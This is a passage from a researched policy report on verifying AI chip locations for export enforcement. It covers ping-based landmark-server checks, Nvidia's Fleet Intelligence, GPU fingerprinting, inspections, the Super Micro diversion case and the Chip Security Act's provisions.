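IAPS gives an example using real delays between cities, with the nearest landmark server in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which over fiber puts it within 933 km of the server. IAPS treats that as enough to rule out China. A chip in Shanghai has a one-way delay of 24.24 milliseconds and could be anywhere within 4,848 km, so officials would investigate.

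The Tokyo chip passes only because the calculation assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber. If it used the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be up to about 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai is slightly closer than that, so an honest chip would fail. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS thought the stricter assumption might cause more than half of chips to fail wrongly. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip.

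Repeating the check also helps. The unsigned brief recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist. A sudden change can be a warning too. If a chip responds in 4 milliseconds for a year and then starts taking 40, somebody may have moved it, although the data center may only have changed its internet provider.

### How several landmark servers narrow the area

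The response time to each landmark server limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a second landmark server, in Kuala Lumpur, gets an answer from the same chip in 1.5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 150 km of Kuala Lumpur if the signal travels through fiber, or within 225 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That excludes Singapore and Johor Bahru, which are roughly 300 km away. If the owner had declared a data center in Johor Bahru, this would be good evidence that the chip was somewhere else, though still far from China.

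Overlapping circles can still leave a large area because the fiber limit assumes a perfectly straight cable. Researchers narrow the area by measuring how the network behaves. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), Sheng and colleagues first time messages between landmark servers whose positions are known. They use these times to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay. About 95 percent of the measurements fall within the curve. The method also tolerates a certain share of landmark servers that report false times.

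The smaller area is less certain to contain the chip. Even without cheating, about one measurement in 20 falls outside the curve, and an owner with an unusually direct private cable could make the chip appear closer than it is. The cable could not beat the plain fiber limit, because that limit already assumes the fastest possible route through glass.

With enough landmark servers, this method can place a computer within tens of kilometers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). The unsigned brief cites studies that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers and similar accuracy in the United States with 450.

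*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a comparable result for an AI server with B200 chips, timed from 169 points on RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. The measurements placed the server within 44 km of the data center where it was supposed to be and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The test covered one server, and its operator was not trying to hide it.

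Export enforcement sometimes needs less precision. IAPS thinks several dozen landmark servers worldwide would be enough to show only that chips are outside restricted countries. Africa, Australia and the Americas would need a few each, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need more because they are closer to China and Russia. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers near major data centers.

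These can be ordinary servers, preferably with a direct connection to the internet providers that chip owners use. None has to be in China, because they are meant to confirm that chips are near approved places. Keeping them out of China also makes it harder for Chinese agencies to interfere.

### GPS and stated addresses

Today officials mostly rely on the address the customer gives to know where a chip is. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that this is "kind of an honor-based system". The address is precise, but it is only the customer's claim, and the chip can be moved the day after delivery.

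An alternative is GPS, which calculates a receiver's position from satellite signals, often to within a few meters. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals often can't get through data center walls, and they are also easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who faked the signals with about $200 of equipment, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

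Internet addresses have a similar weakness, since an owner can route traffic through another country with a virtual private network (VPN). In a response-time check, a VPN usually works against the owner because the detour slows the answer.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's stated address | One building | The customer can lie or move the chip later |
| GPS | 3 to 100 meters | Blocked indoors and cheap to fake |
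| Mobile masts and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 meters in cities | Needs an antenna and relies on insecure networks |
| Response time | 10 to 1,000 km | Slow answers are inconclusive |

Response times are by far the least precise of the four, but they are the hardest to fake. They work best when the customer names a building and the landmark servers check whether the chip could be there. For data centers close to a border, O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding satellite signals that carry proof of their origin, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The owner would probably have to install an antenna.

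### The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence

The method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, in what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary prototype. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. It showed that a chip already in wide use can answer signed challenges without new hardware, and that landmark servers do not need their own buildings.

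A prototype does not show how well the method would work for millions of chips. O'Gara and colleagues also ask how often it would wrongly flag honest owners and how it could work in data centers kept disconnected from the internet for security.

Google may have the most experience tracking where chips are. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the company already tracked the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centers. Google did not comment. This is easier than export enforcement because Google controls the buildings that house the chips.

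Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install it on their servers to monitor their chips' health, integrity and inventory. It estimates the chips' location by combining data from the processors with network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Avellar and Grunewald add that the delays are measured on messages to landmark servers that Nvidia itself runs. Nvidia planned to offer the service first on Blackwell, the chip generation that followed the H100's, The Decoder reported.

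The free tool is optional except for the overseas cloud providers that Nvidia has begun requiring to install it. Customers who install it can presumably remove it. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so they would keep working without the tool. Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the tool.

Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the roughly 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist think smugglers brought into China in 2024 alone. The customers who volunteered to use the tool are also the least likely to be hiding anything. Its value for export enforcement depends on how many high-risk buyers must use it and on whether the chip itself signs every timed response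 or the customer's software could supply one.

### The dispute over whether it can be done

Nvidia's position has shifted since 2025. Former congressional staff, recalling private meetings, told Semafor that in 2025 the company said chipmakers could not meet the Chip Security Act's location requirement. Nvidia reportedly said that doing so would take entirely new technology and that owners could easily fool the tracking anyway. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays the Semafor report.

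In public, Nvidia has been less negative. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes it as saying that a software-based version is "technically feasible to develop". The bill's sponsors went further, saying in May 2025 that the technology already existed. After introducing Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, it changed that position and presented the tool as a way "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

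Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, their reaction was that of course they could do it. According to Infobae's report on the interview, Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his version. Foster is recalling a conversation and wants the bill to pass, so Nvidia's public statements about its own product are better evidence. They support much the same conclusion.

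The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, has been more skeptical than Nvidia. In March 2026 it opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Other critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but that objection applies to new hardware. If the keys are already in the chips, Nvidia mainly needs to update the software that controls them, which IAPS has estimated could take as little as six months.

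Some of the resistance to location checks is more about trust than engineering. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia worries that foreign customers will avoid chips they think the US government can control. A response-time check gives a chip's rough location, but it does not expose the data the chip is processing and cannot switch the chip off. Geofencing, in which a chip stops working outside an approved area, would create a remote shutdown mechanism that hackers or governments could abuse. Burga thinks location checks add no comparable risk.

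The prototype and Fleet Intelligence leave little doubt that network delays can show roughly where a chip is if its owner cooperates. Nvidia's other argument, that a dishonest owner could easily fool the system, is harder to dismiss, because nobody is known to have tried, either in the B200 test or among the customers who volunteered for Fleet Intelligence.

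## What response-time checks miss, and the physical checks that fill the gaps

An owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could keep it offline, steal its identity key, interfere with the timing of its responses or take over a landmark server. Each of these tactics has a partial remedy. In its 2024 report, IAPS concluded that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around a response-time check. It compared the check to a spam filter, which is worth having because most spam is crude.

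Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an expensive trick that hides one chip does little harm unless the same money could hide 5,000.

### Four gaps

**Chips in transit or offline.** A chip can answer a landmark server only after somebody has installed it, switched it on and connected it to the internet. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Today's chips also keep working if they never answer, so an owner can leave one chip or 10,000 silent without penalty.

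A registry could make a missing response suspicious by setting a deadline for each chip's first response after delivery. The unsigned implementation brief would also require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. Officials could then compare the number of chips that stop responding with normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a customer with 2,000 chips should lose about nine a year and would need to explain why 200 had stopped responding.

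**A stolen identity key.** Anyone who copied a chip's key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. Such an attack would require specialized laboratory equipment and could ruin the chip, so it would rarely make sense for a single chip worth about $30,000. Each chip has its own key, so attackers would normally have to repeat the attack on every chip. The cost per chip would fall sharply only if they found a flaw that exposed many keys at once.

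*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure that wipes the key if anybody tampers with it and could also disable the chip permanently. Chips already in use have no such enclosure, and the paper accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security.

**Interference with timing.** Slowing a chip's answers is cheap at any scale. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Such delays are a problem for systems designed to pinpoint a chip, but much less of one for a system that only checks whether the chip could be in China, since officials can follow up any slow answer.

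A chip can answer faster than the public internet allows only if it has a private connection. IAPS estimated that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. That is too expensive to make sense for one chip, but if 5,000 chips shared the line, even the higher figure would be only about $23 per chip per month. A distance limit based on the speed of light in fiber already accounts for such a line, so the safest systems use that limit, or the stricter one based on the speed of light in a vacuum, and place landmark servers close to approved sites. A registry also helps, because the response times of a chip registered in Canada have to match those of a chip in Canada.

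An attacker who controlled a landmark server could make it report false times. Breaking into a well-protected server may be expensive, but a single break-in could hide the location of every chip the server checks. The most likely attacker is a government with skilled hackers. In research that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmark servers shifted a computer's apparent location by about 700 km.

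Operators can reduce this risk by spreading the servers among several providers, using each server only for this job, and choosing methods such as BFT-PoLoc that tolerate some false reports. Nvidia runs the landmark servers for Fleet Intelligence itself, so anyone who relies on that tool also relies on Nvidia's security.

Key theft is the only one of these methods whose cost normally rises with every extra chip. A smuggler with thousands of chips and a government's help could use the others at a very low cost per chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect determined states to be able to get around security features built into chips until much more research is done. They recommend combining these features with checks that work in completely different ways.

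### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose recognizing the chip itself, which would remove the need for a secret key. Most AI chips, including Nvidia's, are graphics processing units (GPUs), and manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two GPUs of the same model.

A fingerprinting program makes the many processing units inside a GPU race repeatedly to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, and the recorded results form the chip's fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot reuse an old answer for a new seed. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. Later, a landmark server would send the chip an unused seed from that record and compare the chip's answer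 with the recorded fingerprint.

To test this, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of 2 seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the reference and held back two. They matched each held-back run to the most similar reference fingerprint with the same seed. They identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs.

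This result is promising, but the test was small. With 480 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the two-run method extends down to 98.5 percent, and telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling 100,000 apart. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same when a chip gets hotter, is moved or ages. They also say the method needs to be tested against repeated attempts to break it, since an attacker might learn to imitate a chip.

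Registering each chip would also take the manufacturer about 100 minutes before sale. A weekly check for five years would use up 260 seeds, and each seed would need eight runs of about 2.9 seconds.

The main difficulty is that a run takes about 2,900 milliseconds, while a signal needs only 19 milliseconds to travel from Johor to Hainan and back through fiber. A 1 percent variation in the length of a run would be 29 milliseconds, which the distance formula converts to about 2,900 km. The response time measured by the landmark server would not show whether those milliseconds went to computing or to sending the signal to China. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster would gain the same 29 milliseconds.

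To keep this error below 100 km, the landmark server would need a figure for the length of a run that is accurate to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03 percent. Tee and Happel acknowledge the problem but do not report how much their run times varied. Until somebody develops a much faster or steadier program, fingerprints look more useful to an inspector standing next to the server, for whom 29 milliseconds make no difference. The inspector would still have to make sure the answer came from that server and not another machine on the network.

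### Checks by people

Avellar and Grunewald describe several physical and documentary checks that they think BIS could introduce within about a year.

| Check | Who would perform it | Their rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | BIS, the exporter's compliance staff or an accredited auditor | Low | Forged papers can all agree |
| On-site inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | High | Expensive, and owners can stage it |
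| Fixed cameras | BIS or an accredited auditor | Medium | Somebody could replace the picture |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or an accredited auditor, with the customer's staff holding the camera | Medium | The auditor sees only what the camera shows |
| Short-notice return | BIS or an accredited auditor picks the chips, and a US embassy, consulate or trade office receives them | High | Needs a registry and trained staff |

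The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgment, and they did not test the methods. Some ratings look generous. For example, they rate response-time checks "high", meaning hard to evade even for a well-funded, state-backed group, although they list several ways to evade these checks.

**Tracing documents** means picking a random sample of chips and following each through the paperwork, from the manufacturer to the data center that received it. Software could do much of the document comparison. The method can show that an American company or its foreign subsidiary did not sell directly to a forbidden customer. It works less well once chips are resold, and Avellar and Grunewald expect it to catch only smugglers of low to moderate skill.

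In an **on-site inspection**, the customer first hands over its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. Inspectors then count and photograph the equipment and check a random sample of serial numbers. They need a reliable list of what should be there, and BIS mostly lacks one. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner has bought.

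A site's electricity supply is a useful clue to how many chips it can run. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so running 10,000 of them at full power takes 7 megawatts for the chips alone, which is more than a warehouse with an ordinary electricity supply can provide.

### Why serial numbers are not enough

The Super Micro case shows how a customer might stage an inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged these purchases for customers in China and that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

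The paperwork named the Southeast Asian company as the end user, so anyone tracing the documents would probably have found nothing wrong. When the manufacturer's compliance team came to audit the company in August 2025, the servers had allegedly already left for China. According to the indictment, the defendants deceived the team with thousands of non-working replicas.

They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Prosecutors say that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and broker, and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

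On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun has admitted his part, but no trial has tested the details.

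An inspector who only reads labels can't confirm that the labeled chips are really there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also look for signs of tampering, make sure that equipment works and compare the people they meet with the names they received in advance. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of servers and have each chip sign a fresh challenge with its key. A non-working replica would fail immediately. If the servers are in boxes in a warehouse, the inspector would need to take a few to a place with enough power and cooling, which is inconvenient but much better than trusting the labels.

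A response-time check uses this same signature. If the manufacturer had expected each server to respond from Southeast Asia within a few weeks of delivery, the lack of any response would have warned it long before anybody visited the warehouse. Replicas can't respond to a landmark server either.

### Who could inspect

Because BIS is short of staff, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors to do most of the work. A separate IAPS report also proposes this. No such accreditation exists for export auditors. The auditors would need to know the hardware well enough to recognize a replica, and would ideally have people in the countries where diversion is most common.

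Chip auditors would also have the conflict of interest that auditors of AI developers have. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space. Accreditation alone would not prevent such collusion if the exporter or its customer could choose the auditor. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that BIS should assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work. Rechecking would be easier for chips than for safety policies, because a second auditor can count the same servers.

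### Video inspections and short-notice returns

Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras to watch sites they cannot visit every day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts its cameras in containers that show whether anyone has opened them. In a data center, each camera could sign its footage with its own key and stand in view of another camera, so that anyone who blocked one would appear on the other. Avellar and Grunewald also mention laser scanners that detect movement, which a smuggler would have to deceive at the same time as the cameras.

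Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee could carry one through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable requests make it harder to pass off an old recording or an AI-generated video as live. They do much less to expose a convincing replica, so the auditor should also ask for a signed response from the machine on screen.

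Cameras and visits are also limited to declared sites. An inspector at a declared data center can find out that chips are missing, but not where they went. The IAEA's early focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s.

In a short-notice return, BIS or an auditor would choose serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check that the chips were genuine and send them back. If a chip did not arrive, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

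Avellar and Grunewald think this would be a small burden, because data centers already replace chips that fail. BIS could also lend the owner a chip in the meantime. The burden may be larger than they expect for newer equipment. Nvidia's GB200 puts two AI chips and an ordinary processor on one board, so an owner might have to send all three. The offices would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

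The deadline alone is weaker than it sounds, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier, such as DHL or FedEx. The courier's record of where it collected the chip may be better evidence than the chip's arrival date.

### How many chips to check

Inspections and returns are too expensive to cover every chip, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a great deal. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

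**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips checked)**

As with an auditor's sample of staff accounts, an inspector who checks 60 chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing if 5 percent are missing. For the same chance, the inspector needs to check 300 chips if 1 percent are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are missing.

A sample of 60 chips is about as informative at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000, so sampling saves the most work at the largest data centers. It saves much less at small resellers, which might have only 60 chips in total. The inspector has to choose the sample, because an owner could choose only chips that were still there.

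The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a missing chip will notice. Suppose the owner has put replicas in place of the missing 5 percent and the inspector recognizes one replica in five. The share the inspector can detect then falls to 1 percent, and the sample has to grow from 60 chips to 300. If the inspector only reads serial numbers on stickers and never recognizes a replica, no sample is large enough to reveal the missing chips.

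One missing chip does not prove smuggling. At the supercomputing center's replacement rate, a random sample of 300 chips that an honest owner bought a year ago would have about a 74 percent chance of including at least one that has since been replaced. Owners therefore need to keep records of repairs and disposals, and inspectors need to check whether those records account for the missing chips.

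Returns can be spread over the year. Requesting 25 chips a month, or 300 a year, gives a 95 percent chance of catching an owner that has kept 1 percent of its chips diverted all year.

### A layered scheme

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using response times as a constant first check, because they are cheap and do not disturb the customer, and saving the more intrusive methods for cases that look wrong. For a Malaysian customer with 8,000 chips, it might work like this:

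1. Before shipment, the exporter enters each chip's serial number, buyer and approved site in a registry. BIS or an auditor traces the documents for a sample. If they conflict, the shipment waits.
2. Each chip has to answer a landmark server within, say, 60 days of delivery and every day after that. Suppose that 400 chips stop answering, when ordinary failures would account for about 36 in a year.
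3. The customer has a few days to explain. If a broken network connection is to blame, the customer can show this quickly. If the explanation does not hold up, an auditor directs a video walkthrough to the racks where the silent chips should be.
4. If the chips are not there, or the video looks doubtful, inspectors visit. They check the silent chips and a random sample of the others, and have each one sign a fresh challenge.
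5. If chips are missing without a good reason, or the customer refuses the visit, BIS stops further shipments and investigates.

This sequence uses inspectors' time well, but it begins only if the first check detects a problem. An owner who had copied the chips' keys could produce perfect response times and avoid the later checks. Some customers should therefore be chosen at random for returns and inspections, including those with flawless records.

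The checks also have to fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 30 percent of smugglers would both miss only 9 percent if their failures were unrelated, but as many as 30 percent if the same trick defeated both. All five steps depend on the registry, so none of them would catch a chip that was never registered. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs among their independent layers. A reward for warehouse and shipping workers who report diversion would not depend on the registry.

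An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. Super Micro's compliance team noticed that the Southeast Asian company's orders were growing, put shipments on hold and started audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. Alarms should therefore go directly to BIS as well as to the exporter, because the exporter's managers may want to keep selling to the customer.

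## The American rules on chip location

The Chip Security Act would require a check on the location of covered chips exported from the United States. The Commerce Department could accept a response-time check, an inspection, or a company's formal statement that its chips are accounted for. How much smuggling the law would expose depends heavily on rules the department has yet to write.

### How the bill reached the defense act

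Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required chipmakers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them. In June 2026, Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed a more flexible version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) accepts several kinds of check and gives officials a year to write the rules.

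Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century, so lawmakers like to use it to pass bills that might stall on their own. By early November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. The other, the Match Act, would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

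A scandal at Nvidia then increased support for all three. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Huang resigned on November 12 and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors. Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

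On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that the three bills needed to join the final defense package. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Eastland that the bills had changed little and that the package could come out within days. Congress still had to pass it, but the bills had survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for last changes. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a White House-backed effort to strip a similar measure from the defense package.

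Lawmakers circulated revised texts in November, so the final wording may differ from the June amendment. The final text seems to keep the choice of checks, because Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

### What the June text requires

Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, must require a chip security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and any others the Secretary adds.

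| Time after enactment | Date if the president signs on December 31, 2026 | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | Report on possible upgrades |

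The department would have about three months to collect comments on the proposed rules and finalize them. That is tight for a bureau as short-staffed as BIS, especially since it must also work out how the rules apply in countries that restrict data transfers abroad. The Secretary could require an upgrade up to two years after completing the assessment that recommended it, so on these dates the last upgrades might not become mandatory until late 2033.

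The text names three acceptable mechanisms and leaves room for others:

- **Inspections:** periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved site.
- **Company attestations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity the Secretary considers reliable.
- **Response-time checks:** "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware (the low-level software that controls a device).
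- **Other methods:** anything the Secretary determines can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

Company attestations would suit an American cloud provider that runs its own data centers abroad. The provider would have to certify, in a way that can be verified, that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. But this condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so a foreign company that the Secretary considered reliable could apparently attest without certifying the same control.

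The Secretary may also require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, the Secretary could accept an attestation for an American company's data center in Ireland, but require response-time checks and surprise inspections for a new customer in Malaysia. The text also does not rule out accepting an annual count of serial numbers everywhere, although it would be hard to call that reliable verification, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors who made that kind of check.

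Two of the most useful provisions are optional. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached a destination of concern, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, the bill would require chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, but the June text lets the Secretary decide whether to require this. Without such a duty, BIS might not find out if hundreds of chips stopped responding to location checks.

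The Secretary may also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. This record would serve as the registry required for response-time checks, inspections and short-notice returns. The text authorizes BIS to build it but sets no deadline and provides no funding.

Violations would fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. At $30,000 a chip, an unlawful shipment of 10,000 chips could bring a fine of up to $600 million. Willful violations can also lead to prison.

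### Chips the Act would not catch

The Act covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, so it excludes gaming cards. It also excludes ordinary processors and network switches. Chips already installed abroad would not need a mechanism until somebody re-exported or transferred them, although the Secretary could still check where they are.

The required mechanism only has to detect illegal movement to a destination of concern. Moving a chip from an approved site in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Indonesia could break the terms of its licence without being detected. The rules also would not apply to chips inside the United States. Nobody would attach a mechanism to chips that a smuggler bought there and shipped to China without declaring the export.

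Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, citing licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. That is about six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The Chip Security Act would not have treated the approved chips as diverted if they had shipped, because they had licences. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict such sales.

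Chinese companies can also rent computing power from a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they should be. The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license for some shipments to foreign data centers that provide a large amount of computing power to firms based in China or certain other countries, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

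### Kill switches, hardware changes and the waiver

The June text says it does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The text also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. Its requirements do not cover companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs.

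These limits are weaker than they sound, because a law that doesn't require an official to do something doesn't necessarily forbid it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that prohibited features capable of degrading cybersecurity or disabling a chip without due process. Under the June wording, a future Secretary who wanted hardware changes could cite the power to require upgrades and argue that the limits only remove an obligation. Companies would struggle to challenge this in court, because the text adopts a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A plain prohibition would reassure foreign customers much more.

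The Secretary can also waive any of the Act's requirements to protect American competitiveness. A waiver needs three findings, made in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy:

1. The mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness.
2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Existing export control powers have not adequately dealt with competition from a sufficient volume of foreign chips that are free of the requirement.

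At least 30 days before the waiver, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis that supports it. This is a demanding test on paper, and a general complaint that buyers dislike tracking would not pass it. But the Secretary only has to notify Congress, so lawmakers who thought the analysis was poor would have to pass a new law to stop the waiver.

### Nvidia's own requirement

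On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers prove their chips' locations in BIS audits. The company also says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

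Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer. The officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, which could make it easier to resist pressure to release shipments when a warning threatens a large sale. Prosecutors describe that kind of pressure at Super Micro.

The requirement covers only one class of customer, leaving out others such as resellers and companies that run servers for their own use. Nvidia could also drop it at any time, whereas a legal mandate would bind Nvidia's competitors too and would last until Congress or the Secretary changed it.

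*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg recently found Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data center in Shanghai, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Nvidia's new requirement might have revealed that the servers were missing if the customer was a neocloud, but it would not have applied if the customer was a trading company that never meant to run a data center. The Chip Security Act would apply in both cases because it covers chips regardless of who buys them.

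Fleet Intelligence could become an accepted mechanism under the Act if the Secretary considered its landmark servers trustworthy and its software secure. Nvidia runs those servers, so BIS would be relying on a chipmaker to report problems with its own customers. BIS could reduce that dependence by running some of the servers itself or regularly inspecting Nvidia's.

### Objections to a mandate

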